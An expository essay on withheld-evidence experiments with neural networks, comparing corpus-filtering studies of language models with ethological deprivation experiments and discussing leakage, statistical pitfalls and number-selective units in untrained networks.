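# When a Neural Network Learns a Feature It Was Never Shown: Architectural Prior or Indirect Generalization

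## What it means to withhold evidence from a network

An artificial neural network is a program that learns a task from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Researchers use a withheld-evidence experiment to find out what a group of examples contributes. They remove the group, train a new network from scratch on the rest, and test it for whatever they thought the missing examples taught. The design has a precedent in experiments in which researchers raised animals without some kind of sensory experience. Researchers have withheld grammatical constructions, faces and whole bodies of knowledge from networks.

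A language model (a network that learns to predict text) sometimes favours the correct form of a construction that never occurred in its training text. The way the network is built may have favoured that outcome from the start, related sentences still in the text may have carried the information, or both. Other possible explanations include a careless removal or a bad test. A feature is something a network has learned to represent or to do. It survives if the network still has it after researchers have withheld the examples, and it is lost if it is missing or weaker.

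### What training changes

A network consists of simple units joined by connections. Each unit adds up the signals it receives, weighted by the strength of the connections they arrive on, and passes on a result. What the network computes depends on these connection strengths, or weights, as Doerig, Sommers and colleagues (2022) explain in *The neuroconnectionist research programme*, their account of networks as models of the brain. The architecture is the plan that sets how many units there are, how they form layers, and which connections can exist. Designers need such a plan because the number of possible wiring patterns grows very fast as units are added. Eight units can be connected in 2<sup>64</sup> ways, more than 18 quintillion.

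The training data are the examples, and the objective is a formula that scores the network's output on them; for a language model, the score depends on how much probability the network gave to the word that came next. The optimizer repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the score, starting from initial weights that are usually random numbers. *Superposition mechanism as a neural basis for understanding others* repeats the usual account that a network in this untrained state has no specific function. That is a fair description of the whole network, but a single unit among thousands may already respond, by chance, to something interesting.

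Training traditionally changes only the weights and leaves the other components as initially chosen, as described in *Metaheuristic Design of Feedforward Neural Networks* (2017). Whatever a network learns from its data is therefore stored in the weights, since the architecture, objective and optimizer are chosen before training begins.

Any finite set of examples fits many different rules, so a learner needs some tendency to favour one of them. Researchers call this tendency the inductive bias, or prior, and the part that comes from how the network is built is the architectural prior. The standard example is the convolutional network, a common design for images. Doerig and colleagues note that these networks share weights across positions in the image, so a network that learns to detect an object in one place automatically detects it in others. If such a network is trained only on pictures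 with cats on the left, it should also respond to a cat on the right.

This example also shows that a prior may have little to do with the target. Weight sharing is a general bias because it favours cats on the right only once the network has seen cats on the left, and it would do the same for teapots. A target-specific prior would favour the target whatever the data. When someone claims that an architecture "supplies" a feature, it is useful to ask which kind of prior they mean.

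### A schematic experiment

Suppose the target is the rule that English reflexive pronouns (*himself*, *herself*, *themselves*) agree with the subject of their verb, even when a relative clause puts another noun between the subject and the pronoun. In "The boys who saw Mary hurt themselves", the pronoun is plural because the subject of *hurt* is *the boys*, although *Mary* is closer to the pronoun. A network that had only learned to match the nearest noun would favour *herself*.

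The experimenter now needs a filter, a program that finds and deletes every sentence of this kind. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (Jumelet, 2024) used one that works on the output of a parser, software that labels the grammatical relations in a sentence. The filter deletes a sentence if it contains a reflexive whose verb has a subject with a relative clause inside it, and the clause comes before the reflexive. The construction is rare. The filter removed 0.01 percent of a Wikipedia corpus of about three million sentences, or a few hundred.

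The experimenter then trains two networks with the same architecture, objective and optimizer, one on the full corpus and one on the filtered corpus. The two corpora should be the same size, because a network may do worse just from being trained on less text. Jumelet cut all his corpora to 2.4 million sentences for this reason. The precaution makes almost no difference for reflexives, but another of his filters removed 18.5 percent of the text.

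Initial weights also need to be controlled. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) started each retrained network from the same random weights as its full-data counterpart and presented the remaining sentences in the same order, so that the two runs differed only in the data. The alternative is to train several networks per corpus and compare averages, as Jumelet did with five networks per corpus.

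The test consists of minimal pairs: two sentences that differ in one respect, one grammatical and one not. The network is right if it gives the grammatical one the higher probability. For each pair the experimenter computes a margin,

m = log P(grammatical sentence) − log P(ungrammatical sentence),

and counts the pair as correct when m is above zero. Guessing gives 50 percent.

Good pairs are harder to write than they seem. The obvious partner for the example above, "The boys who saw Mary hurt herself", is a poor choice because "saw Mary hurt herself" is grammatical, so a network could give *herself* a high probability for reasons unrelated to mistaken agreement. Pairing "The boys who met Mary hurt themselves" with "The boys who met Mary hurt herself" avoids this problem. The verb *hurt* also helps because it has the same form here for singular and plural subjects, whereas *were hurting*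 would reveal the subject's number just before the pronoun.

Finally, the experimenter compares the two networks. If the full-data network scores 90 percent and the filtered one 88, the behaviour has survived. If the filtered one falls to 50, it has gone. Both conclusions assume that the full-data network had the feature, which is doubtful for the reflexive. On nearly identical pairs, such as "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves" against the same sentence with *herself*, the full-data networks of Dai and colleagues averaged only 59 percent, with a standard deviation of about 8 points across five networks that differed only in their initial weights. The reflexive is a convenient example for explaining the method, but it would be a poor target for a real experiment, because a fall from 59 percent to chance would be only about as large as the variation between networks.

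### Direct evidence, indirect evidence and leakage

Direct evidence consists of training examples that contain the target. "The girls who met Tom blamed themselves" is direct evidence for the reflexive rule, and the filter removes it. Indirect evidence consists of examples that do not contain the target but help the network learn it. "The boys hurt themselves" could help because it shows a reflexive agreeing with a subject, and "The boys who met Mary were late" could help because it shows a verb agreeing with *boys* across a relative clause. A learner that got what it needed by combining the two would be generalizing indirectly. Dai and colleagues found a real example of indirect evidence in their Wikipedia corpus, "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves," in which the subject contains a second noun but no relative clause.

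The terms "direct evidence" and "indirect evidence" come from research on how children acquire language. *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* (Oba, Oseki and colleagues, 2024) describes direct evidence as usage that the learner observes and can assume to be grammatical, and indirect evidence as evidence from which the learner must infer what is grammatical.

What counts as direct evidence depends on how narrowly the experimenter defines the target. Jumelet's filter removes reflexives after relative clauses but deliberately keeps sentences like "Mary's brother hurt himself", where the learner must also pass over a noun that is not the antecedent. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026) counts as direct evidence any sentence that supports the correct rule against a rival such as "match the nearest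 noun". Its filter therefore removes every sentence in which at least two nouns or pronouns come before a reflexive, including "The girl's brother hurt himself". Because the same sentence can be indirect evidence in one experiment and direct evidence in another, a report that a feature survived without direct evidence means little unless the reader knows what the filter removed.

Some filters rely on word lists. One that Dai and colleagues used removed phrases like *those books* only if the noun was on a fixed list. *Products* was not on the list, so a sentence containing "those products" stayed in and counted as indirect evidence for agreement between *those* and its noun. Most readers would call it a direct example of the target pattern with a different noun. Such an experiment tests whether the network extends a familiar pattern to new words, which is a weaker achievement than learning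 a pattern it has never seen.

Leakage is direct evidence that the filter failed to remove. Filters rely on parsers, so parsing mistakes lead to filtering mistakes. When Jumelet ran his reflexive filter on the test sentences, all of which contain the construction, it caught more than nine in ten, but not all. His filters tend to delete too much, which reduces leakage. Dai and colleagues, who reused them, expected little leakage but did not check a sample by hand.

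Yang and colleagues read 1,000 of the roughly 5,700 sentences with reflexives that remained after filtering and found six leaks. One was "People like her don't often get themselves murdered", which the filter as they describe it should have caught, because two nominals precede the reflexive. They estimated some 30 leaks in a corpus of 1.5 million sentences and judged the number negligible. It may well be, but direct evidence was scarce even before filtering. Their filter removed 0.067 percent of sentences, which would come to about a thousand in a corpus of that size, so thirty leaks would be around three percent of the direct evidence. One would have to measure whether a network can learn the rule from thirty sentences.

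### Behaviour and mechanism

The schematic experiment has so far considered only behaviour, meaning which sentence the network gives the higher probability. Researchers can also look for a feature inside the network, either as a single unit that responds to it or as a direction in the network's activations (a pattern across many units that varies with the feature). Doerig and colleagues treat behaviour and unit activity as separate levels, and a model makes its own predictions at each. Researchers who withhold evidence from a network have to specify the level at which they found that the feature survived.

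Different mechanisms can produce the same answers. Suppose the full-data network has a unit that encodes whether the subject of the sentence is plural and keeps that information until the pronoun. The filtered network has no such unit and instead matches the pronoun to the first noun in the sentence. Both networks would assign *themselves* the higher probability in "The boys who met Mary hurt …", and they would score alike on a thousand pairs built from that template, even though their mechanisms differ. They would give different answers for "The boys' sister hurt …", where the first noun is plural but the correct pronoun is *herself*. An experimenter who neither tests such sentences nor examines the network's internals will wrongly report that the feature survived.

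The opposite mismatch can occur when a unit still encodes whether the subject is singular or plural, but the rest of the network doesn't use that information. The feature would then appear lost in a behavioural test but present in an internal one. Internal tests also have a weakness, because a label such as "plural unit" or "face unit" may only roughly describe what the unit responds to.

Accuracy scores can also hide a weakening in the network's preference. Jumelet found that filtering tends to pull margins towards zero. Where the full-data network had a wide margin, the filtered one could lose much of it and still get the pairs right. An experimenter who reports only accuracy would therefore describe as survival what the margins would show to be partial loss.

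A test can even credit a feature to a learner that lacks it. Yang and colleagues included a test on *wanna*, which English allows in "When do you wanna laugh?" but forbids in "Who do you wanna laugh?". A 5-gram model, which predicts each word from counts of short word strings and has no representation of sentence structure, got 77 percent of these pairs right, presumably through associations between particular words. A neural network with the same score might have learned the grammatical restriction or only what the 5-gram model learned.

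### What could make a feature survive

Suppose, then, that the network trained on the filtered corpus still gives "The boys who met Mary hurt themselves" the higher probability. The candidate explanations are these:

- The architecture favours this kind of agreement over the alternatives that fit the remaining data.
- The initial weights happened to contain the feature, or a good start on it, before training began.
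- The objective or the optimizer steers training towards it, for instance by favouring simple rules over lists of special cases.
- Indirect evidence in the remaining sentences taught it.
- Leakage taught it, because the filter missed some of the direct evidence.
- The test detects the feature in a network that does not have it.

Several of these explanations can be true at once, and each predicts the observed result. Comparing a full corpus with a filtered one cannot distinguish them, because the two runs differ only in the sentences that the filter removed. An experimenter would have to vary or measure something else to tell them apart.

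## What a surviving feature shows, and what a lost one shows

Biologists argued over the same problem long before language models existed. Ethologists, who study animal behaviour as a product of evolution, used the deprivation experiment to find out which behaviours an animal has to learn. They raised an animal without the chance to learn a behaviour, then tested whether the animal could perform it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* gives the example of a songbird raised without hearing its own species. If the bird sang its species' typical song the following spring, the early ethologists counted the song as innate.

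### Lorenz's argument

Konrad Lorenz's *Evolution and Modification of Behavior* (1965) defended this reasoning after more than a decade of criticism. *How Not to Identify Innate Behaviors* (Senchuk, 1986) quotes his definition of the experiment as one that withholds from a young animal "information concerning certain well-defined givens of its natural environment". The standard case is the stickleback, a small fish whose males have red bellies and fight one another. The experimenter raises a male without letting it see a red belly, then shows it a dummy with a red underside. If the fish makes the movements it would use against a rival, Lorenz regards its information about rivals as "fully innate".

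The argument has four steps:

1. The behaviour fits a fact about the fish's world, namely that rivals are red underneath, and such a good fit needs an explanation.
2. Information about that fact can come from only two places: the genome, where evolution stored it, or the fish's own experience.
3. The conditions in which the fish grew up contained no information about the colour of rivals.
4. The fish responds correctly anyway, so the information came from the genome.

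Lorenz accepted that the behaviour needs an environment to develop. The fish needs oxygen, food, light and images on its retina before it can respond to anything, but he argued that none of these could supply information about the colour of a rival's belly. He therefore thought that experimenters could ignore the countless other influences on a growing animal, as long as they were sure that these could not supply the information under study.

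That condition is plausible for a fish tank, where little else is related to the bellies of rivals. It is far less plausible for a text corpus. After a filter removes every sentence in which a reflexive pronoun follows a relative clause, millions of sentences remain. Nearly all of their writers knew the rule the filter was meant to withhold, and much of what they wrote reflects related rules of agreement. An experimenter who copies the design of the stickleback experiment therefore cannot draw the same conclusion without first showing that the remaining text contains no evidence about the target.

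Lorenz held that a surviving response shows that the information behind it is innate. But in a passage that Senchuk quotes, he denies that a stickleback's failure to respond to the dummy would show that the fish normally learns the response. The experimenter may have removed "building stones" that the fish needs to develop what its genome specifies, or the test may have lacked some stimulus that normally releases the behaviour.

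Lorenz's geese illustrate the problem of missing building stones. He believed that greylag geese inherit information about how a partner invites copulation: it lies low in the water and stretches out along the surface. They have to learn what a member of their own species looks like. Hand-raised goslings tried to mount their human foster parents when the humans swam, because a swimmer is longer and lower in the water than any goose. They never tried this with other long, low objects. A gosling raised without a companion would presumably respond to nothing, and an experimenter might wrongly conclude that geese have to learn the posture.

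He also saw that a feature's survival could mislead if the animal learned something very quickly during the test itself. A stickleback that attacks a dummy with a red underside may have inherited only an interest in red, and may learn "in a flash" that the red belongs underneath. Senchuk notes that this possibility reduces how much information counts as innate but does not invalidate the method. Tests on networks usually avoid this problem because the experimenter stops adjusting the weights before testing and scores each minimal pair separately.

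### What survival leaves open

In 1953 the American psychologist Daniel Lehrman published the best-known attack on Lorenz's theory of instinct. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he objected in particular to inferring from a deprivation experiment that a trait is innate without qualification. The experiment shows only that the trait can develop without the factors that the experimenter controlled. If a songbird raised away from its species still develops its normal song, it did not need to hear other birds sing. But it still had food, light, warmth and the sound of its own voice, and the experiment does not show whether it needed those.

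Niko Tinbergen, who founded ethology with Lorenz, came to agree. By 1963 he held that one could state the result correctly only "in negative terms", by naming the part of the environment that did not matter. He also thought that calling behaviours innate harmed research, because researchers tend to stop investigating how a behaviour develops once they have given it that label, when they should be starting to.

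Tinbergen said the withheld factor was not "influential", which goes slightly too far, because an animal may be able to do without something that still affects it. *Influences of Maternal Care on Chicken Welfare* reports that chicks can learn to tell hens apart without having heard any hen before hatching. Chicks that heard their mother from inside the egg learn sooner, early enough to know her voice by the time the family leaves the nest. An experimenter who tested only older chicks would miss this effect.

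If the full-data network and the filtered one both score 90 percent at the end of training, the filtered one may still have taken three times as long to get there. Testing both networks at intervals during training would reveal the delay. Equal scores also don't show how the full-data network learned the feature. The filtered network's score shows that a network can learn the feature without direct evidence, but the full-data network may still have relied heavily on that evidence.

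If we apply Tinbergen's caution, a surviving feature supports only the claim that a network of this architecture, trained in this way on the remaining text, does not need the deleted sentences to reach this score on this test. Even that claim requires ruling out leakage.

Equivalently, whatever remained was sufficient, where "whatever remained" means everything about the network and its training except the deleted sentences. Someone who reports that the architecture supplied a grammatical rule because the rule survived filtering is crediting just one part of what remained, which is the inference that Lehrman criticised.

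### Red spots and ducklings

Senchuk invented a case in which Lorenz's method gives the wrong answer. Suppose newly hatched chicks peck at small red seeds. An experimenter keeps a hatchling away from seeds for a while, then offers it one, and it pecks immediately. The behaviour has survived, so by Lorenz's reasoning it is innate. But suppose the inside of the eggshell has red spots, and the embryo learned to peck at those. No seed caused the spots, but to the chick they are similar enough to seeds that what it learned from them carries over.

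Lorenz argued that if an embryo learns something inside the egg that suits its later life, evolution must have provided a mechanism that teaches it, which he jokingly called an "innate schoolmarm". The learning would then be part of the animal's inheritance. Senchuk therefore adds that the spots appear only when the temperature outside the egg stays within certain limits. The chick's behaviour then also depends on the outside world, and it is no longer clear whether to call it innate or acquired.

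In a deprivation experiment on these chicks, the pecking survives if the experimenter withholds the seeds but is lost if the experimenter removes the spots. Changing the temperature could remove the spots, but it might also disturb other processes in the egg, which is Lorenz's building-stones problem again. Senchuk therefore imagines a slight dose of radiation that removes only the spots. The chicks are the same in both experiments and develop in the same way under normal conditions, yet only the seed experiment suggests that the pecking is innate.

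In the terms used for networks, the seeds are direct evidence and the spots are indirect evidence. Senchuk also considers whether the temperatures that produce the spots might determine whether there are red seeds or insects to eat outside. The spots would then be a guide to the chick's future food, because both have a common cause. Sentences in a corpus are related in much the same way. "The boys hurt themselves" and "The boys who met Mary hurt themselves" both come from people who follow the same grammar, though the first does not cause anyone to write the second. A filter that removes only sentences of the longer kind leaves a great deal of text written by people who follow that grammar.

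An obvious objection is that no real chick hatches from a spotted shell. Senchuk replies that nobody can know how rare such cases are. Finding out would require an independent way to trace how a behaviour developed, which the deprivation experiment was supposed to provide. But a real case already existed. *Development of species identification in ducklings* (Gottlieb, 1982) reports the ninth part of a study of what mallards hear before hatching.

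A mallard hen uses a particular call to make her ducklings follow her out of the nest. Newly hatched ducklings prefer it to the calls of other species, but this preference depends on hearing their own voices before they hatch. *Developmental and dynamic systems* recounts that Gottlieb noticed ducklings vocalizing in the egg and wondered whether they were learning from themselves. The preference disappeared when he prevented them from vocalizing, and when he played a chicken's call to silenced embryos in isolated eggs, the ducklings came to prefer that call. Before these experiments, Lorenz would have had good grounds for calling the preference innate, because ducklings have it even if their eggs were incubated in isolation.

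Gottlieb found that a mallard embryo must hear the contact call that embryos make, at a rate of four notes a second, to show the normal preference for the mother's call after hatching. Experimenters who isolated eggs removed the direct evidence, which was the mother's call. They left the indirect evidence, the embryo's own call, because it had not occurred to them that a duckling might provide it.

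Ducklings may still start with a bias, since their own peeping differs from their mother's call and something must lead them from one to the other. An experiment on related birds also gives evidence of an inherited contribution. *When sounds come alive* describes how researchers transplanted developing neural tissue from quail embryos into chicken embryos, after which the chicks began to prefer quail calls. The researchers changed the animal instead of withholding something from it. The nearest equivalent for a network would be to change the architecture and keep the training data the same.

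### What a loss can mean

Deleting text can make a network do worse on a target for reasons that have little to do with direct evidence. If a filter removed every sentence with a reflexive pronoun, the network might never encounter the word *themselves*. It would then fail on "The boys who met Mary hurt themselves" whatever it knew about relative clauses. The filter that Yang and colleagues used avoids this problem because it keeps thousands of simpler sentences with reflexives. A network could learn from these sentences, which are building stones in Lorenz's sense, that *themselves* is plural and refers back to something.

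The building stones are also indirect evidence for the feature, which makes its loss hard to interpret. Leaving one in the corpus adds a possible explanation if the feature survives, and removing it adds a possible explanation if the feature is lost, so no filter avoids both problems. When a filter deletes more than it should, as Jumelet's tended to do, the experimenter can partly fix this by putting back the sentences that did not contain the target and training another network. If the feature returns, the original loss came from the unnecessary deletions.

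Lorenz's warning about the missing stimulus also applies to tests of networks. A language model that has learned some chemistry from encyclopedia articles may fail a multiple-choice chemistry quiz because it has rarely seen that format. The experimenter can check this with a quiz in the same format on a subject that the filter didn't remove from the training data. If the model does just as badly on that quiz, its low chemistry score is weak evidence that it has lost the chemistry.

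A third possibility is that the network had too little to learn from. Keeping the corpora equal in size only partly guards against this. A filter that removes sentences with relative clauses leaves shorter and simpler sentences, so the network may get worse at long sentences in general. A stricter control is to train a second network on a corpus with different sentences removed, ones that match the deleted sentences in length and vocabulary but lack the target construction. If the second network keeps the feature and the first does not, a general shortage of long sentences is no longer a good explanation.

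Finally, networks trained on the full data may not have learned the feature either. Dai and colleagues' full-data networks, for example, did little better than guessing on the reflexive pairs.

If none of these explanations applies, the loss of the feature shows that the remaining text was not enough for this kind of network, trained this way, to learn it. It also counts against a target-specific prior strong enough to produce the feature by itself. The network could still have a weaker bias that helps it learn the construction from a handful of examples but has no effect without them.

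### Partial loss

Filtering usually weakens a feature without eliminating it, because most features have several sources of support in the data and a filter removes one of them. The shrinking margins that Jumelet found are consistent with this.

A convenient measure is the share of above-chance performance that remains:

retained share = (filtered score − chance) / (full-data score − chance).

If the full-data network scores 90 percent, the filtered one scores 75, and chance is 50, the retained share is 25/40, or about 63 percent. We can't conclude from this that direct evidence contributed 37 percent of the feature and everything else contributed 63 percent. Suppose direct and indirect evidence could each teach the feature almost completely. Removing either would then barely lower the score, so the same calculation would give each a small share, even though removing both would destroy the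 feature.

The psychologist Kurt Koffka made a similar point about behaviour in 1928, in a passage that Senchuk quotes. The strength of an electric current depends on the electromotive force and on the conductivity of the circuit. It makes no sense to ask how much of the current is due to each, but one can ask how much the current would change if the force were halved. A withheld-evidence experiment answers that second kind of question.

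An average can also hide which parts of a feature survived. Lorenz describes experiments by Irenäus Eibl-Eibesfeldt on rats that had never handled solid objects. Eibl-Eibesfeldt also removed their tails, because rats had been using them as a substitute for nest material. When he gave these rats something to build with, they immediately performed complete nest-building movements, which looked the same as those of experienced rats even in slow-motion film. But they did not know when to use each movement and did not coordinate them into useful building. With only a few strips of paper lying flat on the floor, a rat would pat the air an inch above the paper, where the inner wall of a nest would have been.

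A score of 75 percent can hide a similar split. The network may get 95 percent of pairs right when the relative clause is short and 55 percent when it is long. Or two of four networks may have kept the feature at 90 percent while the other two fell to 60. These cases need different explanations, and reporting scores for each sentence type and each network tells them apart.

### "No significant difference"

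Researchers often conclude that a feature survived when a statistical test finds no significant difference between networks trained on the full data and those trained on filtered data. Such a test measures how surprising the observed difference would be if filtering had no effect. When there are few networks and they vary a lot, even a large difference would not be significant.

The reflexive pairs of Dai and colleagues show how serious this can be. Suppose an experimenter compares their five full-data networks, with the standard deviation of about 8 points, with five filtered networks that vary by the same amount, treating the groups as independent. The standard error of the difference between the averages is

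8 × √(1/5 + 1/5) ≈ 5.1 points.

With so few networks, the averages would have to differ by about 12 points to be significantly different at the usual 5 percent level. The full-data average is only 9 points above chance, so even if the filtered networks fell to chance, the test would detect the drop only about one time in three. An experimenter who assumed a feature had survived whenever the difference wasn't significant would usually report that a completely lost feature had survived.

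If the filtered networks score 3 points lower on average, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true effect runs from a loss of about 15 points to a gain of about 9, which is too wide to show that there is no difference. To argue that the feature survived, the experimenter should decide beforehand what loss is too small to matter, say 3 points, and then show that the whole interval lies within that limit. With this much variation, it would take about 55 networks per corpus just to narrow the interval to 3 points on either side of the estimate.

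Adding test sentences does not solve the problem. A thousand minimal pairs give a precise score for one network, but they do not show how a network with different initial weights would have scored. It is better to compare each filtered network with the full-data network that started from the same weights, as the design of Dai and colleagues allows. This can cancel some of the variation if the two runs stay similar during training.

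The same caution applies when a feature seems to be lost, because a filtered network whose score is "not significantly above chance" may still have a weak version of it.

### How much should a result change one's mind?

We can use Bayes' rule to calculate how far a result should shift belief between two explanations. Suppose a feature survives the removal of its direct evidence, and the only two possible explanations are a target-specific prior and indirect generalization from the remaining data. As an illustration, suppose that before the experiment a researcher gives the target-specific prior a probability of 0.20 and indirect generalization a probability of 0.80.

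A network with a target-specific prior should keep the feature without direct evidence, so the researcher gives survival a probability of 0.95 in that case. A network that generalizes indirectly will often keep it too, with a probability of, say, 0.70. After survival, the probability of the target-specific prior is

(0.20 × 0.95) / (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.70) = 0.19 / 0.75 ≈ 0.25.

The experiment worked as planned, but belief rose only from 0.20 to 0.25 because both explanations predicted the result, one slightly more strongly than the other. Training more networks on the same filtered corpus would increase confidence that the feature survives, but would not help explain why.

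Now the researcher removes the indirect evidence as well, and the feature survives again. Given what happened before, this has a probability of 0.90 under a target-specific prior and only 0.15 under indirect generalization, which has lost most of what it would need:

(0.25 × 0.90) / (0.25 × 0.90 + 0.75 × 0.15) ≈ 0.67.

Removing the indirect evidence accounts for almost all of the change in probability, because the explanations make clearly different predictions only when that evidence is gone. The feature's survival is then six times as probable under a target-specific prior as under indirect generalization, compared with a ratio of about 1.4 when only the direct evidence was missing. If the feature had disappeared instead, the probability of a target-specific prior would have dropped to 0.04. Gottlieb's ducklings did lose their preference for their mother's call when they could no longer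 hear themselves, though it had survived isolation from her call.

Lorenz's building stones are a reason to doubt the figure of 0.90, the probability that the feature survives if the network has a target-specific prior. The more text an experimenter deletes, the greater the risk of destroying something that even such a network would need. If that risk lowers the 0.90 to 0.50, survival raises belief in a target-specific prior only to 0.53. The figure of 0.15, the probability of survival if the network generalizes indirectly, is just as open to doubt, since it assumes that the researcher knew what the indirect evidence was and removed most of it. If the filter missed enough for an indirectly generalizing network to keep the feature half the time, and the first figure is still 0.90, survival raises belief only to 0.38.

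## How to tell whether the architecture supplies a feature

An experimenter who credits a feature to a network's architecture has to separate the architecture's effect from the effects of everything else chosen before training. Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, treat the architecture as one of several sources of inductive bias. Others are the distribution of initial weights, the particular random draw from it, the optimizer and the objective.

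### What an architectural prior is

Two networks with the same architecture and training data can differ in whether they end up with a feature, because they started from different random weights. It therefore makes sense to talk about the probability that training produces the feature. Let A and B be two architectures, W the distribution of initial weights, O the optimizer, L the objective and D the training data. Architecture A has an architectural prior for a feature F, compared with B, if

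P(F | A, W, O, L, D) > P(F | B, W, O, L, D).

These probabilities average over many draws from W, so one network learning the feature by chance doesn't show that its architecture favours it. The definition compares two architectures because every network has one, and saying that an architecture favours a feature means little unless we name another that favours it less. The inequality holds for any data if the prior is target-specific, but only when D contains suitable evidence if the prior is general.

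Experimenters can rarely hold W exactly constant, because two architectures seldom have the same number of weights. They usually apply the same rule to both instead, such as drawing weights from a Gaussian distribution whose width depends on how many connections enter each unit. The optimizer is also hard to hold constant, because a step size that suits one architecture may be too large for another.

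W is easy to overlook even with a single architecture. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks*, made their "untrained" network by shuffling the weights within each layer of a trained one. Shuffling destroys the learned pattern of connections but keeps the weight values, which were set by training. If a feature appears in such a network, the experimenter should check whether it also appears with ordinary initial weights.

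An architecture can put a feature in place before training starts, or it can make training more likely to produce it. A convolutional layer with random weights already responds to a shifted picture with a shifted version of its earlier response. An experimenter can observe this in an untrained network, but has to train the network to recognize cats on the left before seeing it recognize cats on the right.

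### Number units in untrained networks

The most direct test is to look for the feature in an untrained network. Much of the debate about this test concerns sensitivity to number. In *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network*, Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019) showed pictures of dots to a convolutional network trained only to recognize objects in photographs. Some units responded most to a particular number of dots and less to numbers further from it, much as certain neurons in monkeys do.

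Two years later, Gwangsu Kim and colleagues reported in *Visual number sense in untrained deep neural networks* (2021) that such units do not even require training on objects. They gave random weights to AlexNet, a convolutional network for images, and found number-selective units whose activity could be used to tell which of two pictures had more dots. They traced these units to earlier layers, where some units respond more strongly as the number of dots increases and others more weakly. A random weighted sum of their responses can peak at an intermediate number of dots.

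If this explanation is right, it gives little support to a prior specific to number. Several layers of random weights produce many different response patterns, some of which will match whatever the experimenter is looking for. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* reports face-selective units in an untrained AlexNet. *Invariance of object detection in untrained deep neural networks* describes units selective for ordinary objects, from a set of categories that included monitors, beds and chairs, for which convolutional networks are unlikely to have built-in priors.

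Number units in untrained networks also differ from those in trained ones. *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network* found that in its untrained network, responses were more variable than in the trained one, preferred numbers clustered at the extremes, and about a third of the number-selective units preferred an empty picture. Such a unit may simply respond less as the picture fills up.

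### Units that pass the test by chance

Large networks contain so many units that some will pass almost any statistical test. AlexNet's last convolutional layer applies 256 filters at each of 13 × 13 positions, which makes 43,264 units. Suppose that none of them responds to number, and that an experimenter calls a unit selective if p < 0.001. The expected number of units that pass by chance is

43,264 × 0.001 ≈ 43.

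Units that share a filter tend to behave alike, so the count in any one network could be well above or below 43, but the average is the same.

Those 43 units may also look convincing on a graph. If an experimenter picks the units that responded most to four dots and plots their average response to the same pictures, the curve will peak at four even if the responses are pure noise. The experimenter can avoid this by selecting units with one set of pictures and measuring them with another. On average, only 0.04 of the 43 chance units would pass the same threshold on the second set.

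In *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, Zhang and Wu (2020) argued that the number-selective units reported by Nasr and colleagues were a statistical mistake. Nasr and colleagues had tested 37,632 units with 336 pictures, seven for each combination of 16 numbers and three styles. The styles controlled for properties such as the total area of the dots. A unit counted as number-selective if its response differed between numbers at p < 0.01 and showed no significant effect of style, alone or in combination with number. In the trained network, 9.6 percent of units passed. Zhang and Wu ran the same test on the same architecture with random weights, and 12.8 percent passed.

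Zhang and Wu then added pictures. With 20 per combination, the share of units in the trained network that appeared sensitive to number fell to about 2 percent, and with 80 it fell to zero. The share in the untrained network also dropped rapidly. Zhang and Wu concluded that the units had never been sensitive to number, and had only appeared to be because there were too few pictures compared with the number of units.

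The criticism is useful, but that diagnosis seems wrong. The number of units affects how many pass by chance, but not what share pass. If the test's statistical assumptions held, about 1 percent of units would pass by chance, however many pictures were used. The original share was almost ten times that, and chance cannot explain the fall to zero either.

The more likely cause is the requirement that picture style have no significant effect. With seven pictures per combination, the test is too weak to reliably detect a slight response to the size or spacing of the dots, so a unit with such a response will often pass. With 80 pictures, the same unit fails. The original experiment treated the absence of a significant effect as evidence of no effect, which is the same mistake as declaring that a feature survived because two averages did not differ significantly. Many of the units probably responded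 to both number and other properties of the dots.

Units can meet the criterion even with many pictures. Zhang and Wu trained another network to classify pictures by their number of dots, and 68.4 percent of its units met the criterion. About 60 percent still met it with 100 pictures per combination. But that network did not represent number very abstractly, since its accuracy fell from 95.6 to 64.2 percent when dot sizes varied 50 percent more than in training.

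A behavioural test can show whether number-selective units affect performance on a task. *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared an untrained AlexNet with one trained on photographs. The untrained network had more number-selective units (7.7 percent against 5.7 percent), but they were less sharply tuned. A simple classifier, trained on each network's activity to identify which of two pictures had more dots, was right 84.5 percent of the time with the untrained network and 85.4 percent with the trained one.

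They also trained a classifier to choose which of two pictures of black and white dots had the higher proportion of white dots. In the hardest pairs, the picture with the higher proportion had fewer white dots. Accuracy was 49.9 percent (chance) with the untrained network and 60.6 percent with the trained one. An experimenter who had used only the easier task would have concluded that training adds almost nothing.

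The classifier learned from labelled examples, so its score of 84.5 percent shows only that information about number is available in the untrained network's activity. The architecture may not have created that information, since the dots were already in the picture. Running the same classifier directly on the pixels would show how much the random layers contributed.

### Readable features in random transformers

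The same problem arises with language models, where researchers often search for features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the language model's activations. For each token (a word or part of a word), the autoencoder converts the activations of one layer into a much longer list of numbers, called latents, and then approximately reconstructs the activations from that list. Because only a few latents can be active at a time, a single latent often has a recognizable meaning. For example, it might be active only on the names of cities.

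In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied sparse autoencoders to transformer language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. Each autoencoder had 64 times as many latents as input activations, and only 32 latents could be active at once. They compared each trained model with the same model at initialization and with two versions in which they had replaced trained weights with random numbers.

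To judge whether a latent had a clear meaning, they gave another language model passages in which the latent was active and asked it to describe what the passages had in common. They then gave that language model passages with certain tokens marked and asked it which markings fitted the description. The scores of the trained and random versions overlapped for the largest model they tested and were further apart for the smallest.

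As a control, Heap and colleagues fed a trained model fresh random numbers in place of each token, so that the same word never had the same representation twice. Scores fell almost to chance. This suggests that the readable latents in the random models came from the consistent representation of words at the input. Even a random transformer represents a given word by the same numbers each time it enters the network, so a sparse autoencoder can find a latent that is active on that word, and a description such as "the word *serendipitous*" will score very well.

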